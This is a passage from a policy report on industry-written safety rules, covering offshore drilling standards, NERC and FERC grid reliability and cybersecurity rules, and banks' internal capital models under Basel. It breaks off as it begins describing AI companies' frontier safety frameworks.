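Under RP 75, a company decides for itself which risks are unacceptable, whereas under the British system it must justify its assessment to the regulator. BP's risk assessment for Macondo considered problems such as a stuck pipe but not a blowout. A British regulator could have asked why the largest hazard was missing and whether any further reasonable precaution remained. The British duty to take reasonable precautions also becomes stricter as safer methods become practicable, without a new rule or a new edition of a standard.

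This approach relies heavily on the operator's own document, so it depends on a regulator that can challenge it. The commission doubted that American regulators would ever match the industry's expertise, partly because companies pay so much more. The British system also did not prevent every serious failure. In 2003 a corroded gas line ruptured on BP's Forties Alpha platform, and BP admitted breaking the law. A gas leak killed two men on Shell's Brent Bravo platform the same year. Shell still chose to use safety cases in the United States, where no law required them.

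### The offshore rules in 2026

BSEE's latest update took effect on August 10, 2026. It adds 23 industry standards and updates 40 others, but only nine of these concern safety, and only one of the nine deals directly with work on wells. The rest cover how oil and gas are measured. BSEE expects no extra costs because the industry already uses the standards. This would be expected if the rules were set at a level almost every company can meet, but companies may also have adopted the newer editions before the law required them.

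Operators still appear to be bound by the 2004 edition of RP 75, along with the requirements that BSEE added in 2013. API (2019) announced a "significantly updated" edition in December 2019, but NIST's *Recommended Practice for Development of a Safety and Environmental Management Program*, a federal record of incorporated standards, lists the 2004 edition as the legal one. BSEE's summary of the 2026 update does not mention RP 75 among the nine safety documents (four standards on integrity management, two on offshore structures, two on bolting and metals, and one on well workovers). CSB had complained in 2016 that the 2004 text was already out of date.

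The government is also reconsidering requirements that it wrote itself. In July 2026 the Interior Department merged its two offshore bureaus, which critics said reversed an important reform made after the blowout (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). In August the department proposed looser rules for exploratory drilling in the Arctic, the Trump administration's second such attempt (Anchondo, 2026, *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements*). The proposal would let companies drill without a standby relief rig, a second rig that can drill into a blown-out well to stop the flow. By September 21 the department had received 248 comments on the proposal and published none (Alaska News, 2026, *Arctic drilling rule would make relief rig optional*).

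## Electric grid reliability: from voluntary rules to federal penalties

Like API's safety management standard, the rules for running America's electric grid began as voluntary and became binding after a disaster. The offshore regulator can ask API for a better standard or write its own rule. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the interstate grid, can order the industry's standard-setting body to produce a standard by a deadline but cannot write the standard itself.

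### Four decades of voluntary rules

Many companies own the power plants and high-voltage lines that make up the grid. When a line fails, its power immediately shifts to other lines. If those lines overload and shut down too, the failure can spread across several states, so each company depends on its neighbours' maintenance.

A blackout in 1965 cut power to 30 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario. Utilities responded in 1968 by founding the body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). It published criteria for planning and operating the grid and relied on peer pressure to enforce them, according to *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025). Two lawyers at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) wrote that history, which gives their own views rather than the agency's.

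The industry doubted voluntary rules before Congress did. *Milestones*, published by NERC, records that NERC's board first called for mandatory compliance in 1992. After two large western blackouts in 1996, some utilities in the region signed agreements to pay fines for violations. Two expert panels concluded in 1997 that voluntary rules would not be enough once power companies had to compete. NERC and the main industry associations agreed on a draft law in 1999, but Congress did not pass it.

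On August 14, 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Ontario lost power, at a cost of roughly $10 billion. Investigators found that several companies had broken NERC's voluntary rules, and that the violations contributed directly to the blackout. Trees had touched power lines, and operators lacked the alarms and training to recognise the problem and respond in time.

NERC then rewrote its policies as 90 measurable standards, which it called "Version 0". They took effect on April 1, 2005, still without legal force. That August, Congress added section 215 to the Federal Power Act, using the industry's draft from the 1990s almost word for word.

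### What FERC approved in 2007

Section 215 lets FERC certify one organisation to write and enforce reliability standards. FERC chose NERC in July 2006, and NERC submitted 107 proposed standards, most of them from Version 0.

FERC ruled on the 107 standards in March 2007 in Order 693, *Mandatory Reliability Standards for the Bulk-Power System*. It approved 83 but told NERC to make significant improvements to 56 of these, and it left the other 24 pending until NERC supplied more information. FERC therefore accepted only 27, about a quarter, without asking for anything further. First and Faugust count more than 330 separate instructions in the order.

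FERC had already warned NERC that a standard must do more than reflect agreement on the "lowest common denominator", a phrase an oil industry official later used about API's standards. FERC still made the 56 flawed standards binding while NERC revised them, because it considered a weak rule better than none. OSHA made a similar choice with its chemical limits in 1971, but FERC also ordered improvements to the rules.

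The 83 standards became enforceable on June 18, 2007, with fines of up to $1 million a day. A year later, NERC filed its first 37 penalty notices, which covered 106 violations, and most carried no fine, according to Troutman Pepper Locke, a law firm. Two companies had to pay $180,000 and $75,000 for failing to control trees near power lines. Florida Power & Light later agreed to pay $25 million over a 2008 blackout.

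### Who may change a standard

NERC's standards are regulator-approved rules, one of the four legal forms by which a private text can become binding. A new standard normally passes through these steps:

1. A team made up largely of industry experts drafts the text.
2. Companies and other interested parties vote on it. Approval normally takes a two-thirds majority.
3. NERC's board, which is independent of the companies, adopts the standard and files it with FERC.
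4. FERC approves the standard or sends it back. It must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, but not to NERC's view of how the standard would affect competition.

FERC can also start the process by ordering NERC to address a particular problem. NERC must respond, but may propose a different solution if it can show that its solution would work equally well.

FERC cannot edit a proposed standard. If it rejects any part, it must send back the whole standard, whereas the Consumer Product Safety Commission could strike one sentence from the toy standard and accept the rest. In 2020, FERC sent back a proposed revision to a standard on equipment ratings because it objected to one provision. Sending back a standard can delay useful improvements elsewhere in the text, which may be why FERC seldom does so. By 2025 it had sent back only three standards, three interpretations and one definition.

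FERC rejects few standards. It usually approves a standard and orders changes at the same time. Between January 2007 and March 2016, it issued 819 instructions about standards, and NERC reported that it had dealt with 773 of them. The low number of rejections is therefore a poor measure of how closely FERC reviews the texts.

It was initially unclear what would happen if the industry voted against a change that FERC had ordered. In 2010 FERC complained that voting had delayed one such change indefinitely, and it told NERC to find a solution. Under the resulting rule, NERC's board can hold a technical conference and then a second vote that needs only 60% approval, or it can have a compliant draft written outside the usual process.

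The board first invoked this rule in 2024. Voters had repeatedly rejected a standard for solar plants, wind farms and batteries because they disagreed about how far to exempt existing equipment. NERC held a conference and revised the draft, which then passed. Voters seem to have approved it because the board could otherwise have bypassed the vote.

### How long revision takes

In 2007 NERC estimated that it could develop most standards within 12 months and complicated ones within 15. By 2010 the average development time was 21.7 months, and NERC had addressed only about 15% of the instructions in FERC's Order 693. FERC must then review each standard, and companies usually get time to comply.

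Together, these stages can take years. FERC ordered major changes to the cybersecurity standards in January 2008 and in November 2013 approved the version meant to complete them. Companies then had 24 or 36 months to comply, as National Law Review reports, so the changes took about eight years to become binding. In July 2024, NERC filed standards for virtual machines (software that lets one computer act as several). FERC's approval took effect in May 2026, and companies don't have to comply until April 2028, according to LexBlog.

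FERC can shorten the drafting stage by setting a deadline. In 2023 it gave NERC 18 months to write a standard on planning the grid for extreme heat and cold, and it approved the standard in February 2025. With 18 months of drafting, a review of two months to nearly two years, and two years to comply, a new standard would take roughly four to five years from order to enforcement. That is much longer than the nine months the 2023 toy standard took, but much faster than most changes to OSHA's chemical limits.

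### Utilities that found nothing critical

The first cybersecurity standards let each company decide how much of its own equipment they covered. FERC approved these eight standards in January 2008 and ordered 106 changes to them. Under the first standard, a company had to make two lists:

- Its "critical assets" were facilities and equipment whose loss "would affect the reliability or operability" of the grid. The company chose its own method of assessing this.
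- Its "critical cyber assets" were the computers and networks essential to those facilities. They counted only if they could be reached by dial-up or used a routable protocol, which lets messages pass between networks as they do on the internet.

The other seven standards protected only equipment on the second list, so a company that put nothing on the first list had almost no cybersecurity duties.

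NERC surveyed companies about their lists of critical assets for the second half of 2008. In *Critical Cyber Asset Identification*, a letter to the industry, NERC's chief security officer reported that only 31% of respondents had named at least one (Assante, 2009). The share was 29% among owners and operators of power plants and just under 63% among owners of transmission lines.

Assante offered innocent explanations. Most of the smaller companies did not own anything very important to the grid. Engineers also design the grid to survive the sudden loss of its largest single component, so they may not think of any one component as critical. But an attacker could disable or misuse many components at once. Many companies seemed to have started from an empty list, so Assante suggested that they instead assume everything was critical and then rule items out.

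The survey cannot show how many companies were gaming the definition, but they had a reason to. Each asset they named brought costs and possible fines, and NERC would not begin auditing the lists until July 2009. The test for routable protocols gave companies another way to exclude equipment. Power Magazine's *Introduction to NERC CIP Version 5*, by a former utility security specialist, reports that owners excluded a wide range of equipment simply by avoiding such protocols.

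FERC (2009) called the results "of significant concern". In 2008 it had already ordered NERC to provide for outside review of companies' lists, but the order was still outstanding in 2011.

### Fixed criteria replace self-assessment

NERC examined companies' methods and concluded that they generally failed to identify all critical assets. In February 2011 it proposed 17 fixed criteria instead. Among other things, these covered power plants of at least 1,500 megawatts (MW), substations operating at 500 kilovolts or more, and the main control centres. FERC's *Version 4 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2011) compares the number of critical assets under the two approaches:

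| | Companies' own assessments | Fixed criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Control centres | 425 | 553 |
| Substations of 500 kilovolts or more | 270 | 437 |
| Share of substations of 300 kilovolts or more | 50% | 70% |

The larger counts support the suspicion that companies had left out important equipment. However, the criteria also removed some smaller power plants that their owners had considered critical, and they did little to protect generators that can restart the grid after a total blackout. NERC expected about 507 of these generators to count as critical, but 273 had no critical cyber assets and so would have no cybersecurity duties.

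NV Energy, a utility, objected that size was a poor measure of importance, since the criteria would include large lines that the wider grid could do without. FERC answered in its *Version 4 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2012) that NERC had given an adequate reason for its numbers. NERC had based the 1,500 MW figure on the largest reserves that grid operators keep ready in case a power source fails, so a larger loss could exceed them. The criterion covered about 146 generating sites, with 29% of the country's generating capacity.

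FERC had a different worry about fixed criteria. A public threshold could tell attackers which equipment companies did not have to protect.

Companies effectively skipped this version because another soon replaced it. FERC's *Version 5 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2013) divides computer systems into high-, medium- and low-impact tiers. The 1,500 MW test now separates medium from low at power plants. Companies have some duties even for low-impact systems, so misclassifying a system no longer leaves it with no protection.

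### Staying below 1,500 MW

The test measures how much generation a single computer system can disrupt within 15 minutes, so an owner can change the result by rearranging a plant's controls. If one control system runs two 800 MW units, an attack on it could stop 1,600 MW, which makes the system medium-impact. Giving each unit its own control system makes both systems low-impact, because neither can stop more than 800 MW, even though the plant still produces 1,600 MW.

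Engineers call this a "unit split". *Thoughts on NERC CIP v5 Unit Splits* (2012), an engineering commentary, warns that it is harder than it looks on a network diagram. The owner must trace the cables and control logic to make sure no system can affect both units, and may have to reroute or redesign some of them. Shared equipment, such as the fuel or water supply, may stay above the threshold, in which case the owner would still need much of the security equipment, training and auditing it had hoped to avoid.

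A unit split can be legitimate. A rule-change request filed with NERC describes separating systems this way as an efficient use of resources that the criteria allow. Unlike a lease designed to come in just below FASB's 90% test, the split also has a safety benefit, because an attacker who breaks into one control system can stop only half the plant.

That benefit shrinks if both systems run the same software, since one flaw could let an attacker into both. The 1,500 MW test also does not account for attacks on several plants at once, which Assante had warned about in 2009. Three separately controlled plants of 1,400 MW each would fall below the threshold, although losing all three would remove 4,200 MW from the grid.

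It is unclear how many owners have split their plants. There is better evidence that companies take low-impact systems less seriously. NERC and its regional enforcement bodies listed "insufficient commitment to low impact CIP programs" among four main problems in ERO Enterprise's *2024 CIP Themes and Lessons Learned* (2024). (CIP, for critical infrastructure protection, is NERC's name for these standards.)

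### Cold weather: ten years of voluntary advice

After a 2011 freeze in the Southwest, NERC began writing a standard to keep power plants running in cold weather. It ended the project after one of its committees ranked extreme weather as a low priority and judged voluntary guidelines sufficient. First and Faugust call this "one of the most regrettable missteps" in NERC's record.

Some companies did not follow the guidelines. Severe cold disrupted the grid again in 2014 and 2018, but in 2019 a third of the power plant owners and operators in one survey still had no provisions for winter. NERC restarted its work after the 2018 event but had not finished by February 2021. That month, a winter storm in Texas killed hundreds of people and led operators to impose the largest deliberate power cuts in American history.

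NERC submitted its first cold-weather standards that June, and FERC approved them in August without ordering changes. They require plant owners to prepare for cold weather by protecting equipment from freezing, inspecting it every year and training staff. NERC then wrote a second set, which requires owners to correct weaknesses in their equipment. FERC had not yet ruled on the second set when another major storm, Elliott, hit much of the country in December 2022.

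FERC approved that set in 2023, but it ordered about six changes within 12 months. Several concerned wording that could have let owners avoid the new duties:

- NERC's text was vague about which plants it covered. FERC accepted that plants not expected to run in cold weather need no protection, but said exclusions should be rare.
- Owners could declare themselves exempt because of technical, commercial or operational "constraints". FERC told NERC to define these objectively and to choose an authority to check each claim.
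- Owners had 60 months to protect existing plants and no deadline at all for some repair plans. FERC ordered a shorter period and a deadline.

The exemption for constraints repeated the flaw in the "critical assets" standard, since each company would have judged for itself whether the rule applied. Some owners argued that having no guaranteed way to recover their costs should also count as a constraint. FERC replied that they could seek recovery in separate proceedings about electricity prices.

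FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standards EOP-011-4 and TOP-002-5* (2024) approved two related standards in February 2024, less than four months after NERC filed them. The disputed requirements took longer, and in January 2025 NERC's board again invoked its special procedure, this time to complete the changes FERC had ordered to the freeze-protection standard.

NERC took ten years to produce its first binding cold-weather rule and then revised it several times in less than four years. The main delay came while the rules were voluntary. Once a binding standard existed, FERC could identify its weak definitions and order NERC to fix them.

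### Outages, costs and small companies

No blackout on the scale of 2003 has occurred since the standards became mandatory. Trees still touch power lines, but none of these incidents has caused a cascading failure. The worst, in 2007, cut power to about 40,000 customers. Major blackouts in Florida in 2008 and the Southwest in 2011 began with human error, and in both, operators knew too little about the state of the grid.

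This record is encouraging but hard to interpret. The two great northeastern blackouts were 38 years apart, so two quiet decades could be partly luck, as First and Faugust acknowledge. Companies also improved their equipment and training after 2003 for their own reasons. The many deaths in Texas show that a grid can fail badly without the uncontrolled cascade that NERC's first standards were meant to prevent.

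There is less evidence on the burden of compliance. A recent rule on low-impact systems applies to 1,673 organisations and will take them 257,642 hours of work a year, according to PolicyRisk's *FERC Bolsters Cyber Defenses for Low-Impact Power Grids*. That is exactly 154 hours each, so the estimate appears to assume that a small municipal utility needs as much time as a large power company. If that is even roughly right, the rule places a larger burden on small utilities relative to their size.

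The tiers ease this burden, since small utilities own few medium- or high-impact systems. Small utilities' associations also joined other trade groups in telling FERC that the rule would reduce the risk of coordinated attacks (American Public Power Association, 2025). They would probably have been less supportive if they had expected the rule to drive their members out of business.

There is little sign that the standards have protected established companies from new rivals. For years they favoured some newcomers, because many solar and wind farms were too small to have to register with NERC. FERC ordered a change in 2022 after groups of these plants repeatedly shut down together when a fault occurred elsewhere on the grid. The size threshold for such plants fell from 75 to 20 megavolt-amperes, a measure of capacity similar to megawatts. NERC expected that about 97.5% of the solar and wind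 plants on the main grid would then have to follow its standards.

The clearest advantage for established firms is the exemption that delayed the 2024 standard for solar, wind and batteries. Owners of existing equipment may avoid upgrades that would be prohibitively expensive, while newer plants must meet the full requirement. But any standard for long-lived equipment would be hard to write without a similar allowance.

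### Should the industry write the rules?

Mabee (2021), a critic of grid security, argues that utilities write the standards and fill them with exemptions, so the rules cover only parts of the grid. The Energy Department inspector general's 2011 audit, *Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's Monitoring of Power Grid Cyber Security*, found that the early cybersecurity standards lacked common protections. The standards also did not define critical assets adequately, according to Infosecurity Magazine's report on the audit, *Audit criticizes FERC for lapses in electric grid cybersecurity standards*. The Center for Regulatory Effectiveness quotes the auditors as blaming these problems partly on FERC's limited authority.

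The critics have a point about NERC's first drafts of the cybersecurity and cold weather rules, which left companies to decide whether the most expensive duties applied to them. Companies that vote on a rule have a reason to prefer such wording, although they know their equipment better than any regulator.

FERC noticed the problem each time, but it had to ask the same industry to fix it. If FERC had been able to edit the standards itself, it could have required outside review of critical assets in 2008 instead of waiting for NERC. It would also have needed enough engineers to get the details right. MMS's failures offshore show what can happen when a regulator lacks that expertise.

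A narrower reform would let industry keep drafting standards but allow FERC to impose its own temporary text when NERC misses a deadline. NERC has moved partly in this direction on its own. Since 2023, its board has been able to order a standard in extraordinary circumstances when the normal process fails, even without an instruction from FERC.

### The rules in 2026

In September 2025 FERC gave NERC 18 months to strengthen its rules on equipment and software suppliers (FERC, *Supply Chain Risk Management Reliability Standards Revisions*, 2025). In March 2026 FERC approved stronger protection for low-impact systems, which make up most of the grid's computer systems (FERC 2026). The March change grew out of a NERC review published in October 2022, so even this fairly modest revision took more than three years to approve.

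When NERC published a plan for its cybersecurity standards in January 2026, its vice-president for standards, Soo Jin Kim, said the grid was "evolving faster than the scope and cadence of standards development". According to the American Public Power Association, she added that a growing share of important equipment falls outside the medium and high tiers.

The 2026 changes also give companies back some discretion. Under the older cybersecurity standards, a company that could not meet certain requirements for technical reasons had to report this and get an exception approved. The standards that take effect in April 2028 instead require compliance "per system capability", so the company will document the limits of its own equipment and keep the records for auditors. FERC questioned this wording in September 2025 but recognised that the old procedure was burdensome.

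## Bank capital: letting each bank measure its own risk

The power grid's first cybersecurity standards let each utility decide which of its own equipment was critical. Bank regulators went further, and since 2007 have let many large banks use their own statistical models to calculate how much capital the law requires of them. Regulators set the same threshold for every bank, but each bank supplies the measurement that determines whether it meets that threshold.

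### Capital and the Basel agreements

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from shareholders instead of depositors and other lenders. A bank with €100 of loans, €92 of deposits and €8 of capital can lose €8 before its depositors lose anything. Shareholders often prefer less capital, because profits are then larger relative to the money they have invested and because deposit insurance or a government rescue may cover part of a large loss. Governments therefore require banks to hold a minimum amount of capital.

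Most countries base that minimum on agreements of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors. The agreements have legal force only in countries that write them into their own law. Basel I, the 1988 agreement, sorted assets into a few groups, each with a fixed risk weight between 0 and 100%. A bank multiplied the value of each asset by its weight and added up the results to get its risk-weighted assets. It needed capital of at least 8% of that total. Ordinary company loans all had a weight of 100%, however likely the borrower was to default.

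Basel II (2004) gave banks a choice. Under the standard approach, most company loans kept their 100% weight. A bank with its supervisor's approval could instead derive the weight from its own estimates:

- The probability of default (PD) is the chance that the borrower will default within a year. It describes the borrower, so two banks that lend to the same company should arrive at similar figures.
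- The loss given default (LGD) is the share of the loan that the bank would lose if the borrower defaulted.
- The exposure at default is the amount the borrower would owe at that point.

In the simpler version of this approach, the bank estimated only the PD and regulators supplied the other values. In the advanced version, it estimated all three, along with the loan's maturity. German supervisors approved a model only after the bank had used it internally for at least three years. The bank then had to check the model against actual defaults every year.

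### How a lower estimate saves capital

For a company loan, the required capital per euro lent is, in outline:

LGD × (stressed default rate − PD) × maturity factor × 1.06

The stressed default rate is the share of such borrowers that would default in a year so bad that only one year in a thousand is worse. The formula calculates it as N[(G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)], where N is the cumulative normal distribution and G is its inverse. R represents how closely borrowers' fortunes move together, and regulators set it between 12% and 24%. The formula subtracts the PD because banks should use their income and reserves to cover ordinary losses. Longer loans have a higher maturity factor, and the 1.06 raises every requirement by 6%.

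Suppose a bank lends €10 million without security to a large company for two and a half years, with an LGD of 45%. If it estimates a PD of 0.38%, the stressed default rate is about 8.33%. Subtracting the PD leaves 7.95%, and 45% of that is about 3.58%. Multiplying by a maturity factor of 1.37 and by 1.06 gives about 5.2%, or €519,000. Other estimates give different amounts for the same loan:

| Estimated PD | Risk weight | Required capital |
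|---|---|---|
| None (standard approach) | 100% | €800,000 |
| 0.54% | 76% | €609,000 |
| 0.49% | 73% | €585,000 |
| 0.38% | 65% | €519,000 |
| 0.06% | 23% | €186,000 |

Lowering the estimate from 0.54% to 0.38% saves €90,000. The same 0.16-percentage-point cut, from 5.16% to 5%, would save only about €13,500, so a small change matters most for borrowers who already look safe.

### What German banks reported

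Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, tested banks' estimates using the German central bank's register of large loans. Of the 1,603 banks in their sample, 45 adopted internal models. Supervisors approved their models one loan portfolio at a time, over several years. During the transition, a bank reported probabilities of default (PDs) for all its portfolios, but only the PDs in approved portfolios affected its capital requirement.

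The researchers looked for companies that borrowed from two of these banks at once, where one bank's loan was in an approved portfolio and the other's was in a portfolio still awaiting approval. Both banks were estimating the chance that the same company would default within a year (its PD). Between 2008 and 2012, PDs were 22–29% lower in approved portfolios, where they affected capital. A typical estimate of 0.38% should then have been between 0.49% and 0.54%, which would raise the capital for the example loan by 13–17%.

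Comparing all the loans shows that the lower estimates were also wrong:

| Average, 2008–2012 | Approved portfolios | Portfolios awaiting approval |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated PD | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Loans that defaulted within a year | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks charged more for the loans they reported as safer. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have raised required capital on the unsecured part of the approved loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. Most of that increase comes from the quarter of loans with the lowest estimated probability of default, where the average estimate was 0.06% and the actual default rate was 0.53%.

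That ninefold gap probably exaggerates the bias. Sorting loans by estimated PD puts accidental underestimates in the lowest group, so a gap would appear there even if every bank were honest. But honest errors should also have made the PDs in the highest group too high on average, whereas defaults there were 1.2 times the estimates.

Banks do not seem to have lowered the PDs of loans already on their books, which did not change noticeably when a portfolio gained approval. But in approved portfolios, PDs for loans made in the year after Basel II took effect underestimated defaults in 2009 by about 0.8 percentage points more than PDs for loans made in the year before. Loans in portfolios awaiting approval showed no such difference. One possible explanation is that staff left out unfavourable but subjective information, such as doubts about a company's managers, when they rated new borrowers.

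### Innocent explanations

The recession probably doesn't explain why the estimates for approved loans were too low. Defaults exceeded those estimates in all five years, including the recovery, while the same banks' estimates for loans awaiting approval were about right or slightly too high. Poor models are also an unlikely cause, because the approved models were better than the others at distinguishing borrowers who later defaulted from those who did not.

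The "winner's curse" is harder to exclude. If several banks make honest mistakes in estimating a company's risk, the most optimistic bank needs the least capital and can offer the cheapest loan. That bank tends to win the business, so new loans end up with low PDs even if no bank has deliberately lowered its estimates. This would fit the finding that the bias was concentrated in new loans, but it fits less well with the higher interest rates, since a bank that won by underestimating risk should have charged less. However, the researchers had to infer the interest rates from repayments and company accounts, and could do so for only 11,759 of roughly 297,000 yearly loan records.

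The researchers also considered whether strict supervision had stopped banks from correcting bad models. Banks under the advanced version, which gave them more freedom, reported lower risk weights and suffered higher losses than banks under the simpler one. This suggests that supervision had not stopped them, but the comparison was not statistically reliable once the researchers controlled for differences between banks and borrowers. They do not accuse the banks of fraud, and their results could also mean that supervisors failed to notice the problem or were too close to the banks.

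Supervisors had a difficult job because they examined hundreds of models separately and could not see the interest rates on individual loans. In a portfolio of 500 borrowers, a true PD of 0.38% produces about 1.9 defaults a year, and a true PD of 0.54% produces about 2.7. Because defaults vary by chance, it would take many years to tell the two apart, and a bank that reported the lower PD when the higher one was true would hold less capital throughout.

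### Banks that disagree about the same borrower

In the United States, several banks often share one large loan. In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) compared 15 banks' estimates of the probability of default (PD) for 14,870 such loans between 2010 and 2013. For each loan and quarter, they measured how far each bank's PD was from the median of the banks reporting on that loan. One bank's PDs averaged 25% below the median, and another's averaged 69% above it.

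Banks with less capital tended to report less risk. When a bank's main capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its estimated probabilities of default (PDs) were about 0.07 percentage points lower. Across whole portfolios, the gap between weakly and strongly capitalised banks reached about one percentage point, enough to change a typical loan's risk-weighted value by a third. Under-reporting risk raises a bank's capital ratio, so it should have partly hidden this pattern.

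Plosser and Santos followed each bank over time to test whether some banks hold less capital and worry less about borrowers because they tolerate more risk. They found that a bank's PDs tended to fall relative to other banks' when its own capital ratio fell. Incompetence would not explain this pattern, because it would produce errors in both directions. The study also controlled for how selective each bank was about joining loans, in case weaker banks joined only those they were optimistic about. The link between capital and PDs was weaker for publicly listed borrowers, where more public information leaves less room for judgment.

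This design cannot show which bank was right, because it compares the banks' estimates with each other and not with actual defaults. Some banks were also still in a trial period, when their PDs did not yet determine their capital. The pattern was clearer among foreign banks than among American ones, where one of the two main measures was not statistically significant.

Plosser and Santos found that low capital had the strongest effect for risky borrowers, whereas the German study found the most under-reporting for safe ones. Both papers present their result as evidence of a motive, and both explain it with the same curve relating required capital to estimated risk. According to the German study, a small cut in the risk estimate saves the most capital on a safe loan. Plosser and Santos argue that a risky loan needs a larger cut to save the same amount. Because the curve can explain either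 pattern, both patterns are weak evidence of intent. The comparisons between banks with more and less capital are more persuasive.

### Trading losses above the reported maximum

Banks also use models to set capital for the shares, bonds and other assets they trade. A bank reports its value-at-risk, the daily loss it expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. Its capital requirement is the ten-day equivalent (the daily figure times √10) multiplied by at least three. Supervisors count "exceptions", the days in the past year when losses exceeded the reported figure. The multiplier is three for up to four exceptions, then rises in steps to four for ten or more.

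This penalty is mild. A bank with a true value-at-risk of $100 million needs about $949 million of capital. If it reports $80 million, it needs only $759 million. If losses then exceed the reported figure often enough to raise the multiplier to four, it needs $1,012 million, just $63 million more than if it had reported accurately. By then the bank may find it easier to raise capital. Supervisors can impose other penalties, such as closer scrutiny, but the formula does little to deter a bank that is short of capital today from underreporting its risk.

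Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected data on exceptions at 16 large American, Canadian and European banks from 2002 to 2013. An accurate model should produce about 0.63 exceptions a quarter, and the banks averaged 0.54. But the average was 0.09 before 2007 and rose to 1.52 during the 2007–2009 crisis.

When a bank's equity, as a share of its assets, fell by one standard deviation, the bank had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, after adjusting for its usual record and for conditions that affected every bank at the time. Greater trading risk alone should not produce more exceptions, because a bank that takes more risk should also report a higher value-at-risk. The extra exceptions therefore suggest under-reporting, and Sizova also found evidence of it in a larger sample.

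The crisis could have produced the same pattern without deliberate under-reporting, if the banks that lost the most equity were also the ones whose models no longer fit the market. To test this, Begley and colleagues used the line between four and five exceptions. A bank just below the line has a strong reason to avoid another exception, while a bank just above it has already incurred much of the penalty and so loses less by under-reporting. Banks just above the line had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it. This is good evidence of deliberate under-reporting if a bank with five recent exceptions has about as good a model as one with four. Some doubt remains because the study covered only 16 banks and most of the exceptions came in a single crisis.

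### What large banks gained

Internal models were expensive to build and maintain, so in Germany only the largest banks adopted them. The 45 banks that did had average assets of €133 billion, a hundred times the average for the rest. Regulators had intended to reward them for the expense with slightly lower risk weights. For loans still awaiting approval to use the models, the standard risk weight averaged 61.6%, and the models' formula would have given 59.0%. Approved loans had an average weight of 49.0%. Some of that difference may reflect different borrowers, but the gap was still about 6.5 percentage points for loans to the same company in the same year.

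After the reform, lending by the banks with models rose by about 9% relative to lending by other banks, although the two groups had grown at similar rates before it. Behn and colleagues also found that, within the large banks, loans in approved portfolios grew about 8% more than loans in portfolios still waiting for approval. This makes it less likely that large banks pulled ahead for other reasons.

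This is clearer evidence of entrenchment than any of the older industrial standards provides. A small bank could need more capital to lend to the same company with the same chance of default. The banks that gained were also those whose failure would do the most damage. Borrowers may have benefited from the additional lending, though, and the researchers did not weigh that benefit against the risk to the financial system.

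### A floor under the models

In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed to limit how much capital a bank can save by using its own models. Under the "output floor", a bank's risk-weighted assets must be at least 72.5% of the figure under the standard approach. Suppose a bank has €100 billion of risk-weighted assets under the standard approach and €50 billion under its own models. At a capital requirement of 8%, the bank would need €4 billion of capital based on its models alone, and the floor raises this to €5.8 billion. The committee also set higher minimum probabilities of default and stricter rules for making estimates. Separately, the European Central Bank began a review of internal models that involved more than 200 on-site examinations.

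A bank can lower its capital requirement by understating its risk only until the requirement reaches the floor. The floor also raises the requirement for a bank whose loans are safe enough to justify a lower one. Such a bank could then replace some of those loans with riskier company loans that carry the same standard weight, without needing more capital.

Regulators have been slow to introduce the floor. The European Union's 2024 amendments to its capital rules set it at 50% for 2025 and 55% for 2026, with the full 72.5% due in 2030. At the 2026 level, the bank in the example needs €4.4 billion of capital. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority postponed its version to January 2027, with the full floor also due in 2030.

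The United States already limits the advantage in another way. Its largest banks must calculate their capital requirements twice, once with their own models and once with standard weights, and meet both. In March 2026 the federal regulators proposed a single calculation with fixed methods for banks with at least $700 billion in assets, which would end the use of internal models for credit risk, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). Banks could still use models for trading risk, and the regulators would not apply the international floor to them, according to Mondaq's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework*. The regulators' 2023 proposal had met a significant backlash, according to the law firm Debevoise (2026).

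Smaller American banks could also choose the new calculation. Some would then need less capital but face more complexity, according to Covington's *Banking agencies propose wide ranging capital reforms* (2026). The rule was not yet final in early December. Schroeder (2026) reported in *Bowman* that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, expected a vote by the end of the year.

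### The case for using models

Banks can exploit crude risk weights without making any false estimates. Basel I required €800,000 of capital for every €10 million lent to a company, whether the company was strong or weak. Weak companies paid more interest, so a bank could earn more on the same capital by lending to them. Regulators introduced models partly to remove that incentive, with some success. German banks that used models increased their lending most to companies with low estimated PDs. But the banks also underestimated these companies' PDs the most, so the shift towards safer borrowers was smaller than it looked.

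The German models were better at ranking borrowers than at estimating how many would default. A bank can rank companies correctly while understating the risk of all of them, and capital depends on the estimated level of risk as well as the ranking. Regulators could in principle keep the ranking and correct the level, for example by raising a bank's requirement when defaults repeatedly exceed its estimates. That would work best for riskier loans, which default often enough to provide evidence within a few years.

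Supervisors could also build the models, which would remove the bank's direct control over the estimates. Behn and colleagues doubt that this would solve the problem, because banks would still have reason to change their behaviour once the rules were in place, making the supervisors' models less accurate too. American regulators have instead proposed making fixed weights more sensitive to risk, according to a summary by the OCC (2026), the agency that supervises national banks. Banks could still look for the riskiest loans within each category, but having more categories should leave them less to gain from doing so.

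## AI companies' capability thresholds in 2026: what a regulator would be adopting

A bank that uses internal models estimates its own risk, but regulators write the formula and set the minimum capital. An AI company with a frontier safety framework writes its own capability thresholds, chooses the tests, decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and picks the safeguards that follow.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such framework in September 2023. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed that December. Google DeepMind also has one.

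### From a feared harm to a safeguard

The three frameworks use different vocabulary but work in roughly the same way:

1. The company describes how a model could contribute to severe harm, for example by helping a novice make a known pathogen.
2. It sets the capability threshold at what a model would have to be able to do before that harm became realistic.
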